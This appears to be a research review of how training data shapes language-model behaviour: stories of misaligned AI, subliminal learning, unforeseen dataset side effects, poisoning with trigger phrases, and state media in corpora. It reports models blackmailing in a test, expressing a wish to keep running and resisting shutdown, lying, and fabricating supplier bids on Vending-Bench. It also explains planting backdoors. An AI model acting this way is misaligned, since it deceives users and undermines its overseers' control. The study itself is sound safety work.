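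According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026), Anthropic thinks the blackmail came mainly from internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. The experiments don't establish this, because the good stories that reduced the blackmail might have done so whatever its cause. Kutasov and colleagues didn't remove the dystopian text and retrain the model, which would have been a direct test. Geodesic's filtered model comes closest to such a test, but it was far smaller.

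### The dispute over removal

The case for removing stories about treacherous AI rests on the drop from 45% to 31% in Geodesic's base models, and on the fact that most users don't need a model that knows the plot of *The Terminator*. TurnTrout rejects the objection that this would deceive the model, because a developer who trains a model on more maths than code isn't hiding the existence of code from it. Even if a model works out what is missing, it won't necessarily start behaving like the AIs in the missing text.

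However, people increasingly ask models about AI policy, and a model trained without this text would give poor advice about the risks. In a comment on TurnTrout's essay, Raemon argues that one of the best uses of a slightly superhuman AI would be helping to make much more powerful AIs safe, and that it couldn't do this without knowing how they might fail. A model also needs some idea of why developers consider an action bad. If it discovers a way to cheat during reinforcement learning and has never read that this is wrong, it has less reason to stop.

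Removing text about AI may also not address the cause of the behaviour. TurnTrout cites an analysis that traced a model's stated wish to keep running to the training documents that influenced it most. The top one was a script featuring HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Bronson Schoen, another commenter, pointed out that the next was about a man dying of thirst who faces a snake. A filter for text about AI would keep that second document, and it would be hard to find a corpus of human writing that doesn't include the desire to survive.

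AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* comes from the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems deceive their developers. The group's main argument is that reinforcement learning and other later training shape a model's values far more than pretraining text does. If so, a model trained to pursue goals could learn that power is useful for almost any of them without ever having read about it. Geodesic's experiments show that pretraining can leave a mark after ordinary post-training, but they included no reinforcement learning, so they don't answer this argument. (Geodesic had in fact used *AI 2027* as a source for some of its test questions.)

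Removing bad examples might also hide warning signs of misalignment. A model that hasn't learned stock phrases about paperclips or escape could pass a test that looks for them, even if it has learned to cheat in some other way. Adding good examples carries the same risk if they resemble the test too closely. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios like their blackmail test improved scores on that test but not on a broader audit, and warned that this makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much rarer.

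Much of the controversy is over a separate question, whether people should stop writing about dangerous AI. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project agreed with TurnTrout's claims but wanted the essay to say that interventions should target the AIs rather than what people discuss. TurnTrout added a note saying so, and doubted that self-censorship would make a noticeable difference among trillions of tokens. Martin Randall, another commenter, argued that if ordinary human text does make AIs dangerous, developers need to know, and they can only find out if people write about it.

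Geodesic favours adding good examples, giving context to naturally occurring discussion of misalignment, and filtering selectively. It would consider removing detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, because these could help the model detect when it is being monitored. This is more like filtering out dangerous knowledge than filtering out bad role models, and a developer can do it without removing every mention of AI.

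Marks and colleagues also give a reason why removing bad examples could never be enough. They want assistants to be comfortable with being switched off or modified, and able to work with many copies of themselves. Few characters in existing fiction have these traits, so people have to write new examples.

### Keeping the text but changing the character

A developer could also keep everything people have written about AI and discourage the assistant from identifying with it. One way is to label the text, as conditional training does with toxic text. Knight Lee, commenting on TurnTrout's essay, suggested having a model insert remarks into worrying passages, in which a well-behaved AI says that the outcome would be awful and isn't certain to happen. The project behind *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* annotates pretraining text. At one point it had annotated 10 million samples and was aiming for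 100 million, enough for a training run on 1 trillion tokens.

Another way is to give the assistant an identity with no earlier associations in the training data. Geodesic tried this by inventing a special token, a symbol that appears nowhere else in the corpus, and using it as the name of a virtuous character in 28,872 stories. The stories covered many places, periods and conflicts, and their morals came from a list of principles for good AI conduct. The researchers mixed the stories into the midtraining data and then told the model that it was this character instead of an AI.

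The model chose the misaligned option less often than the unfiltered model, but more often than a model trained on documents based on the test. The comparison with the unfiltered model is unfair because Geodesic also removed text about AI from the corpus, which lowers the rate by itself. The experiment also doesn't test the idea's main attraction, that developers could leave such text in. A fairer test would add the stories to an unfiltered corpus and compare the model's answers as the new character with its answers as an AI.

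The commenter aggliu worried that if a model learns to play a character defined entirely by its virtues, a jailbreak or fine-tuning on the wrong data might make it play the character's exact opposite, with all the bad behaviour at once. The model has to learn what the character would refuse to do, and an attacker could then ask for a character who does those things.

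## Datasets with effects their makers did not foresee

Geodesic and Anthropic wrote their documents about AI to change how models behave, but training data can also change behaviour in ways the developer didn't intend and may discover only after releasing the model. Anthropic disclosed one such case in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026). It had trained the previous model, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents, which are other AI programs that try to take advantage of it. Anthropic found that this training contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and left it out of Opus 4.8.

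### What Claude lost along with the dishonesty

Anthropic described the training only briefly. It used the term "training environments", so the model probably learned by practising simulated tasks rather than by reading documents. A model that practises bargaining can do better by bluffing, so the side effect makes sense in hindsight.

Leaving the training out had a downside that appeared in Vending-Bench 2, a test from the company Andon Labs. In the test, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, and its score is the final bank balance. The effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

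| Effort setting | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | $10,937 | $2,992 | –73% |
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 | –27% |

According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 made less money because it fell for scams more easily and got worse deals from other agents. It also avoided the misbehaviour that Opus 4.7 had shown in the game.

The missing training probably doesn't account for the whole drop at maximum effort. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs reports that Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens at that setting as Opus 4.7 did. It therefore filled its context more often and had to condense its history more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects this made it lose useful details. If so, the 27% drop at high effort is a better guide to how much the training helped.

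It is also unclear how much removing the training improved the model's honesty. When Anthropic released Opus 4.8, it reported that the model was about four times less likely than Opus 4.7 to let flaws in its own code pass without comment, but it did not attribute this to the removed training.

Anthropic said it was working on training that would improve business skills without harming honesty. This may be difficult, at least while the test counts only money. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that a later model, Opus 5, set a record on Vending-Bench while fabricating bids from suppliers, breaking truces and ignoring refunds.

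### How unrelated data can carry a preference

A careful reader of the business training data might have guessed that it would encourage bluffing. In other cases, reading the data would not help. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that a model can pick up another model's preference from data unrelated to that preference.

In a typical experiment, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls and then ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune a "student" (the same model without the instruction) on the remaining lists. Afterwards, the student often names the owl as its favourite animal.

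The strength of the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned student models on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. Students named the cat as their favourite animal only 3% of the time when training could change all their parameters, but 87% of the time when it could change only a rank-1 adapter, a small add-on that can shift each weight matrix in just one direction.

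One might expect the opposite, since developers often use small adapters to limit how much fine-tuning changes a model. Feng and colleagues suggest that such limits favour simple solutions. A student model with many free parameters can fit the number lists through thousands of small adjustments, but one with few may fit them most easily by developing a general preference for cats.

There is a mathematical reason why number lists can contain a preference. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, consider a model that has to predict the teacher's answers when given an instruction $s$. If the teacher's own instruction was $s^*$, the average loss is

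$$\mathcal{L}(s) = H + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,s^*)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x,s)\big)$$

where both terms are averages over the questions $x$. The entropy $H$ doesn't depend on $s$, and the second term is zero when $s$ is the teacher's instruction. In theory, then, no other instruction predicts the lists better than the one about loving cats. In experiments with four animals, the loss was 0.410 with the true instruction and 0.516 with the model's default one. A student can reduce its loss by coming to behave as if it had received the instruction.

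The original experiments worked reliably only when teacher and student had the same base model. According to Anthropic's summary, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. This suggests that the lists contain patterns that are specific to one model and meaningless to others.

Preferences pass between different models more easily when the teacher answers ordinary questions. In a variant called phantom transfer, students from other model families pick up the preference even after researchers remove every answer that seems to hint at it. But according to Feng and colleagues, follow-up work found that the filter had missed subtle traces of the preference, which people and language models can often identify by reading the answers.

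Political leanings can spread this way too. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained teacher models to side with one group, such as Democrats or Republicans, in opinion surveys. They then had the teachers produce training data for other tasks, with no explicit opinion questions. Smaller models trained on this data, including models from other families, acquired the teachers' leanings.

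### Selecting examples that a biased model would favour

No model has to write anything new for this kind of effect to occur. In logit-linear selection, the researcher takes an existing dataset and decides which examples to keep. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, rank the examples by how much more probable they become when a model has a particular trait. For an answer $y$ to a question $x$, the score is

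$$\log p(y\mid \text{trait},x)-\log p(y\mid x)$$

where "trait" stands for an instruction such as "you love the sea". The table shows made-up probabilities for four existing answers, none of which mentions the sea.

| Answer to | Without the trait | With the trait | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to store onions | 0.0010 | 0.0012 | 0.18 |
| What to write in a birthday card | 0.0020 | 0.0023 | 0.14 |
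| How to fill in a tax form | 0.0040 | 0.0038 | –0.05 |
| How to add fractions | 0.0030 | 0.0024 | –0.22 |

The top-scoring half of the examples would form a dataset about onions and birthday cards. Each example is slight evidence that the writer loves the sea, but the evidence adds up. A score of 0.18 means that the answer is 1.2 times as probable with the trait as without it. If the odds against the trait start at a million to one, 76 independent answers with this score would make the odds even. A network doesn't explicitly do this calculation, but the persona selection model describes post-training in similar terms.

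The main version of the method uses pairs of better and worse answers. It subtracts the worse answer's score from the better one's and keeps the pairs with the largest difference. Aden-Ali and colleagues used such selections to make models prefer a particular animal, switch language or adopt an evil persona.

Hu and colleagues applied the method to Tulu 2.5, a public collection of real preference data. Training on the subsets they selected made models flattering or misaligned, even when a different model had scored the examples. Ordinary answers, unlike lists of numbers, therefore seem to contain some patterns that affect many models in the same way.

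Feng and colleagues did not see this effect when they weakened the penalty that keeps a student close to its starting point during preference training. The version for single answers, whose score appears above, seems less reliable. When another group used it to select one dataset for each of eight behaviours, only four had a detectable effect.

Logit-linear selection is a filter whose score is the logarithm of a ratio like the one that quality classifiers estimate, with a biased model in place of the reference set. A developer who ranks documents by the probability a certain model assigns them could therefore select for that model's biases without meaning to. But Aden-Ali and colleagues deliberately selected for each trait, so their results don't show how often this happens by accident.

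### Thousands of ordinary-looking datasets

Until recently, researchers had found or built only about 90 datasets with surprising effects, according to figures in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026). One consisted of outdated bird names, and a model fine-tuned on it answered as if it were the nineteenth century.

In November 2026, Ye and colleagues published 6,575 more datasets. Each contains about 150 questions and answers, and fine-tuning a model on it makes one of eight behaviours more common, such as threatening the user, resisting shutdown or acting distressed. The questions in one dataset were all about everyday topics unrelated to distress, but a model fine-tuned on it responded to criticism with repeated apologies.

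Automated searches for these datasets produced 9,119 candidates that seemed to bring out the intended behaviour in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. A stronger model judged the answers again and confirmed the effect for 72% of the candidates. Language models rated many of the datasets as looking just as natural as real data for training assistants.

Besides the original small model, Ye and colleagues tried the datasets on five others with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, and 72% of the datasets worked on all five. The share was 84% for datasets whose effect other language models had predicted from the text, but 53% for those whose effect all of them had failed to predict. The most surprising effects may therefore depend more on the particular model.

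Ye and colleagues tested whether people could predict the effects by showing 64 of the datasets to machine-learning researchers, who chose from the list of eight behaviours. The results below are for the 21 researchers who passed an attention check. Many datasets caused several behaviours, so any of them counts as a correct answer in the main measure.

| What counted as correct | Guessing | Researchers | Frontier model |
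|---|---|---|---|
| Any behaviour the dataset caused | 50% | 63% | 86% |
| Only the behaviour it was built to cause | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

The first-row scores are less impressive than they look, for both people and models, because about 67% of the datasets made the model trained on them more likely to resist shutdown. Someone who gave that answer every time would have beaten the researchers, and the frontier model often gave that answer when it missed the intended behaviour. The second row better tests insight into a particular dataset, and the frontier model's lead over the researchers is larger there.

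The overlap also raises doubts about what some of the datasets teach. Before fine-tuning, the small model often responded to questions about shutdown with disclaimers or stock refusals. Ye and colleagues think fine-tuning made it more willing to engage with them. In those cases, fine-tuning may have made the model less evasive without giving it a new preference to keep running.

Many of the effects were modest, and some disappeared when Ye and colleagues trained on the same data again. They tested only single answers, not long conversations or tasks. Because they searched for datasets with side effects, the size of the collection doesn't show how common such effects are in the data developers normally use. Still, the examples are evidence that a dataset can look harmless to an expert and change a model in an unwelcome way.

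### Why removing suspect examples often fails

If particular examples cause an unwanted behaviour, a developer should be able to find them, remove them and train again. Rosser and Lee tried this with Olmo 3. They took the 7-billion-parameter model after midtraining and fine-tuned an adapter on about 25,000 conversations, a 1% sample of the set the Allen Institute had used. They then looked for the source of seven behaviours in the resulting assistant, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of every question, a liberal lean, telling users their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

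They scored every conversation for its likely contribution to each habit in four ways:

- A language model read the conversation and rated it.
- A probe compared the model's activations on it with activations typical of the habit.
- Another method checked whether fine-tuning had shifted the activations on the conversation in the same direction as it had on questions that bring out the habit.
- A more expensive method used gradients to estimate how much the conversation had influenced the model's answers.

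Removing the highest-scoring 10% or 25% of conversations was generally no better than removing the same number at random, except that it did make refusals less common. After Rosser and Lee removed the top 10%, the model told users that their feelings were valid just as often as before, even though fewer than 0.2% of the conversations contained "valid" together with a word like "feeling" or "concern". They also deleted the bold markers from all the training data, and the model still used bold text as often as before.

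The same methods worked when the cause was concentrated in one part of the data, so bad scoring doesn't explain these failures. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 harmless conversations with 6,000 containing risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment. They then used each method to choose half of the mixture for removal.

| How they chose what to remove | Share of the risky advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
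|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0% | 18.7% |
| At random | 50% | 13.9% |
| Gradients | 71% | 12.2% |
| Shift in activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model's rating | 97% | 0.0% |

Rosser and Lee think that most of the seven habits did not come from particular conversations. Olmo 3's midtraining data already contains instructions and worked reasoning, so the model may have learned how assistants typically behave before fine-tuning began. Fine-tuning on almost any conversations would then be enough to bring out that behaviour. In line with this, a model fine-tuned only on coding problems also leaned liberal and tended to present both sides. It did not become more likely to refuse harmful requests, the one habit that filtering could reduce.

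They also repeated part of the experiment on a version of Olmo 3 that had not been through midtraining. Filtering worked somewhat better there, particularly for the habit of validating feelings. This supports their explanation, but they tested only two habits this way.

The experiment approximated the real training process with a small sample. On a test of whether answers were usable at all, 49% of the fine-tuned model's answers passed, compared with 98% for the published Olmo 3 assistant. Some of the differences that Rosser and Lee tried to trace may therefore have come from the model just learning to stay on topic. A full-scale run might also teach the model habits that the small sample couldn't.

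### Replacing answers instead of dropping them

Google DeepMind had the same problem with a much larger model. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* attributes most of the Gemini models' safety-related traits to pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage of training on example conversations, rather than to reinforcement learning. This contradicts the AI Futures Project's view that reinforcement learning matters far more than the text used earlier in training, though DeepMind's researchers warn that the finding may not hold for other models. Removing the examples that showed a bad trait often worked poorly.

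Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (June 2026) examines three traits that Gemini 3 Flash had after supervised fine-tuning. The model expressed distress when users kept telling it that it was wrong, doubted that the year was 2026, and resorted to blackmail in a version of the fictional scenario Anthropic used to test Claude. Olmo 3 had none of these traits after its fine-tuning, although it probably wasn't capable enough to notice the opportunity for blackmail.

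The researchers took 10,000 questions from Olmo's training data and fine-tuned the Gemini 3 Flash base model on them several times, changing only which model had written the answers. When Gemini 3.1 Pro had written them, the blackmail and the doubts about the date persisted. With Olmo's original answers, which came from two other models, both traits largely disappeared. Distress, by contrast, fell when the questions changed and hardly depended on which model had written the answers.

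The researchers then narrowed down the cause. About 7% of the questions had answers that mentioned a date, and about 5% had answers that involved role-play. When the researchers replaced Gemini's answers to the date questions with Olmo's, the model stopped doubting the date. Doing the same with the role-play questions stopped the blackmail. But when they dropped those questions instead, both traits remained almost unchanged.

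The score from logit-linear selection offers one way to understand this difference. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each role-play answer from Gemini scores 0.5 for blackmail and each of its other answers scores 0.02, while Olmo's answers score –0.5 and –0.02. With 500 role-play questions and 9,500 others, the totals are:

| Role-play answers | Other answers | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | 250 + 190 = 440 |
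| Dropped | Gemini | 0 + 190 = 190 |
| Olmo | Gemini | –250 + 190 = –60 |
| Gemini | Olmo | 250 – 190 = 60 |

Dropping the worst answers reduces the evidence for the trait, but all the remaining answers are still evidence for it. Replacing the worst answers adds evidence against the trait. The last row also matches the experiments, in which Gemini's answers to these small groups of questions were enough to produce the trait even when Olmo's answers were used for the rest. Google DeepMind did not measure such scores, and isn't sure whether the remaining answers reveal a whole character or just contain milder examples of the same behaviour.

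The three traits responded differently to these changes, which suggests that the model doesn't simply learn all of Gemini's traits together. Blackmail was easier to bring back. Using Gemini's answers for only 89 questions, which one of the two models had refused to answer, noticeably increased it. Subliminal learning in the strict sense is an unlikely explanation, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash don't share starting parameters.

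Maini and colleagues also got better results from rewriting unsafe text than from removing it. Unlike removing an answer, replacing it requires a source of better answers, such as a model that doesn't have the trait.

The amount of opposing data needed to correct a model's political leaning depends on the training method. Liu and colleagues gave 11 copies of a model different leanings by varying the share of Democratic and Republican answers in the training data from 0% to 100%. The models usually leaned further than their data did. A second round of fine-tuning on a roughly balanced set of example answers brought every copy back to the middle. Direct preference optimisation on balanced data left the copies close to where they had started, and correcting the most extreme ones with this method required a clear majority of answers from the other side.

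### Forecasting effects before training

A developer who could predict side effects from the data would not have to train a misaligned model to discover them. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) tests such predictions with more than 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery. Each answer is an estimate of the probability that fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will make a given failure clearly more common. The datasets include deliberately flawed advice, harmless questions and answers, and real training data mixed with different amounts of bad examples.

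Frontier models did poorly when asked directly to predict whether a failure would appear. They scored between 0.48 and 0.65 on AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5. AUROC is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the failure appeared than to one where it didn't. Models asked to predict how training would affect them did worse than chance.

Chen and colleagues got better results by splitting up the task. A language model samples 100 to 200 of a dataset's 1,000 examples and writes a report on any harmful patterns. Another step rates how consistently the data pushes towards the failure in question, and how broadly it pushes towards bad behaviour. A simple statistical model then combines these ratings with how often the failure appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs and how often the target model already shows it.

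This method scored 0.80 on unseen models and datasets. On a set of questions where half the failures appeared, it was right 69.7% of the time. Its average squared error was 0.134. The failure appeared in about 22% of the test cases, so always predicting 22% would give an error of 0.22 × 0.78 = 0.172.

The forecasts relied almost entirely on the rating for bad behaviour in general. The method is therefore better for identifying a harmful dataset than for predicting which failure it will cause. It is still useful as a warning, but it might not help with a dataset such as outdated bird names, which don't encourage bad behaviour of any kind.

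Ye and colleagues' frontier model looked much better at prediction than Chen and colleagues' forecasters, partly because its task was easier. It only had to choose which of eight behaviours each dataset caused. The forecasters had to judge whether an effect would appear at all, and whether it would be large enough to count in a particular model.

Forecasting has so far been less useful for cleaning data. Chen and colleagues used their ratings to remove suspect examples from UltraChat, a real set of training conversations. Models trained on the remaining data usually chose fewer misaligned options in multiple-choice questions, but in open-ended conversations they behaved little better than models trained on the full set, which is consistent with other failures of filtering.

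Hu and colleagues tried to recover the hidden instruction by searching for the one that, when placed in front of a dataset, makes its answers easiest to predict. For number lists from teacher models with a preference for a particular animal, 18 of 20 searches returned an instruction that named the animal. The method even worked on datasets that had failed to influence a student model, and on the subsets of real preference data selected for flattery or misalignment. However, the theory behind it assumes that one instruction shaped all the answers, which won't be true of a dataset that many people and models contributed to.

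### What might carry over to pretraining

These experiments all used fine-tuning or other late training, and none pretrained a language model. There are good reasons to expect weaker effects in pretraining, because a document makes up a far smaller part of a pretraining corpus than an example does of a fine-tuning set. If the 150 examples in one of Ye and colleagues' datasets averaged 400 tokens each, they would make up the whole of a fine-tuning run but only about one token in 100 million of Olmo 3's pretraining. Such a small amount of text has to compete with everything else in the corpus, unless someone plants it to make the model respond to a rare phrase.

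The variety of a pretraining corpus should also weaken the effect. In fine-tuning, every answer comes from the same assistant, so small clues about its character add up. A web corpus has millions of authors, and a model learns to tell them apart to predict what each will write. A slight bias in some of their pages therefore reveals little about the assistant that the model will later be trained to be. Strict subliminal learning also depends heavily on the new model sharing a starting point with the model that wrote its data. Pretraining normally begins with random parameters, so the two models don't share one.

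The risk is greater when one model writes or selects a large part of the corpus. Feng and colleagues found that adding new examples strengthened subliminal learning, while repeating a small set did not have the same effect. Training all of a model's parameters, as pretraining does, required far more examples than training a small adapter. But developers can now generate billions of tokens of synthetic text, and they use language models to choose among trillions of tokens of web pages. If the model choosing the pages has a consistent leaning, it could affect the whole corpus without making any single document look suspicious.

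These results probably apply most directly to midtraining, because it is much shorter than pretraining and often uses text written by a few models. Rosser and Lee's results suggest that some of an assistant's habits already come from this stage. If so, a developer who searches only the fine-tuning data will not find their cause. To check, a developer could adapt Google DeepMind's method by having a different model write synthetic documents on the same topics and repeating only the midtraining.

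## Deliberate small changes: planted documents, advocacy and rewritten text

Some people change training data on purpose, and their changes can be as hard to spot as unintended effects. Anyone who publishes on the web, including governments, campaigners and people who want to sabotage a model, can get text into an open corpus. Curating the corpus excludes most of them but gives the curators more influence.

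### About 250 documents, whatever the size of the corpus

Data poisoning means planting documents in training data so that a model learns a behaviour its developer did not choose. Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the corpus. If so, large models would be harder to poison, because even 0.1% of a huge corpus is more text than most attackers could publish.

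Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into 6 to 260 billion tokens of ordinary text. The documents were meant to teach the models a harmless behaviour, writing gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

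This seems to conflict with Gu and colleagues' finding that models learn nothing from a source below a certain share of the corpus. A likely explanation is that a rule about one rare phrase takes up little capacity, and that nothing in the clean text contradicts it. Suppose a phrase appears $n$ times in planted documents, always followed by the unwanted behaviour, and $m$ times in clean text, never followed by it. A perfect predictor would then give the behaviour a probability of

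$$\frac{n}{n+m}$$

after the phrase. If the phrase appears nowhere else, $m$ is zero and the probability is 1, however much clean text there is. But if someone planted 250 documents about a politician whose name appears a million times elsewhere, the probability would be about 0.025%. The figure of 250 therefore tells us little about how much text it would take to change a model's view of a familiar subject.

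Souly and colleagues did not test whether the behaviour survives post-training, or whether more complicated behaviours need more documents. In a separate experiment, they trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this behaviour. They suggest filtering data before training and searching finished models for hidden behaviours. Developers have an advantage in defending against these attacks because the attacker has to act first, so they can inspect both the data and the model afterwards.

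### When clean data strengthens the effect

Adding clean data to defend against poisoned fine-tuning data can instead make the poisoning effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 lists of numbers from a teacher model that had been told to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and every prompt requesting a list mentioned the name Michael. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists whose prompts used other names or no name, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

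The same pattern appeared with the outdated bird names that make a model answer as if it were the nineteenth century. Adding current bird names raised the rate of such answers from 8.1% to 71.9% when the prompt contained the trigger name. In another test, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming its grading criteria when instructed to. Adding clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers under that instruction from 6.7% to 15.7%, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model.

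Clarke and colleagues explain this as a problem of telling two causes apart. In the poisoned lists, the name and the number task always appear together, and training tends to link German to the task, which doesn't come up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. In their simplified model, the share of the trait that the student picks up is

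$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how similar the two tasks are, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises this to 76%, but adding unrelated text leaves it at 3%.

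In the German experiment, replacing the clean lists with general instruction data eliminated the effect. The danger may be smaller in pretraining, because most of a pretraining corpus is unrelated to any particular planted document, but Clarke and colleagues did not test this. For fine-tuning, a developer should test a suspect dataset together with the data it will be mixed with, because it may look harmless alone. The researchers also suggest removing templates and tags that identify where each example came from, though they haven't tested this defence.

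### Governments that publish in bulk

A government could influence a model without a secret trigger by supplying much of its training text on a subject. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus, for text coordinated by the Chinese state. They compared the Chinese documents with government-scripted newspaper articles and with articles from an app that distributes officially approved news. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with one of these sources. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword.

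Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a blocklist of official sites would have missed most of them.

Waight and colleagues gave the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 extra pretraining on Chinese documents, followed by ordinary post-training in English. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to China's government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. Other state-controlled news and random Chinese web pages had weaker effects, so some of the change came from training on more Chinese text of any kind. Llama 2's original training data also contained little Chinese, which probably made the model easier to influence.

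Commercial models show a pattern consistent with this. Human judges compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions about Chinese politics in Chinese and in English, and rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to the government 75% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50%. Across 37 countries, commercial models tended to be more favourable to a government in the local language if the country had less press freedom. That is only a correlation, and nobody outside the companies knows exactly what these models were trained on, but the extra pretraining shows that state media can have this effect.

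Publishers who opt out of training data can make the imbalance worse. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb, a widely used web corpus, for pages from state-owned or state-funded media. These made up only 0.2–0.6% of English pages. But between 2013 and 2025, the share of them from outlets under government editorial control, rather than independent public broadcasters, rose from 39% to 93%. Much of the final jump came from independent outlets blocking web crawlers. These figures use each outlet's 2025 classification, which counts Voice of America as controlled. With 2022 classifications, the share rises from 33% to 82%.

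Smaller languages are more exposed to state media, which supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in the multilingual version of the corpus. More than half of those pages came from controlled outlets.

Some developers respond by filtering. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports removing Russian state propaganda and filtering Russian-language web pages on certain topics more strictly. It argues that Russian law suppresses opposing views on these topics, so the web reflects what people may publish rather than what they think. This is a good reason not to treat the natural proportions of a corpus as neutral. But neither filtering nor reweighting can supply the missing views, because nobody in Russia was allowed to publish them. The developer could add Russian-language writing from outside the country, but would then have to choose which writers to include.

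### What campaigners have managed to change

Campaigners have fewer resources than governments, but they can edit Wikipedia, which many developers sample more heavily than ordinary web pages. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) is about a volunteer group that made 125 edits adding sourced material on animal welfare to 115 Wikipedia articles. The edits followed Wikipedia's rules, and the researchers disclose that they belong to animal welfare organisations.

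They fine-tuned a model with 1 billion parameters on 118 passages from these edits, and another copy on 118 random Wikipedia passages. On animal welfare text, the model trained on the edits had a perplexity of 8.4, 32% lower than the 12.4 of the copy trained on random passages. The original model's perplexity was 11.9. They also trained on all 236 passages and estimated how much each one affected the model's predictions. The ten most influential passages were all from the edits for questions about animal welfare, compared with four to six of the ten for other questions about the same companies and people.

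Brazilek and colleagues' evidence is much too weak to support their conclusion that the edits have already shaped the models that millions of people use. The comparison passages were about unrelated subjects, so almost any text about animal welfare would probably have outperformed them. The edits made up half of the passages in the experiment, but they would be a tiny fraction of the trillions of tokens used in pretraining. The researchers estimate that the effect is diluted only two to five times in frontier models, but they get this figure by comparing pretraining runs with each other, not with their own small fine-tuning set.

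Lower perplexity also doesn't mean that a model has adopted an opinion, since it may just have learned the vocabulary. After running into this problem, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) designed a better test in *Assert, don't describe*. They wrote 50 questions with two answers each, one that sided with animals and one that acknowledged the concern but reached another conclusion. The two answers used nearly the same words about animals. The score is the difference between the model's average log-probabilities per token for the two answers.

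For each of ten features of writing, the researchers fine-tuned models on 100 short passages that had the feature and 100 that lacked it. The table shows how much higher the score was with the feature than without it. A difference of 0.174 means the pro-animal answer became about 19% more probable per token, relative to the other answer.

| Feature of the passages | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Mistral, 7 billion parameters |
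|---|---|---|
| Certainty | +0.192 | +0.013 |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Emotion words | +0.171 | +0.043 |
| Evaluative claims | +0.164 | +0.039 |
| Narrative structure | +0.162 | +0.029 |
| Severe harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Set in the present | +0.069 | +0.069 |
| Concrete sensory detail | –0.064 | –0.072 |
| Hedged claims | –0.142 | –0.095 |

The tenth feature, writing in the first person, made no clear difference. On the larger model, the effects of certainty, emotion words and evaluative claims were also too small to distinguish from chance. Brazilek and Dunn conclude that models pick up a position from text that asserts it, but not from text that describes a scene.

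Both models already favoured the pro-animal answer to 48 of the 50 questions before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning usually lowered the small model's score, even when the passages had one of the favourable features. Only moral vocabulary, evaluative claims and severe harm raised it above its starting point. For that model, assertive writing mostly reduced the loss of its existing pro-animal leaning. The researchers did not test whether any of the effects survived later training.

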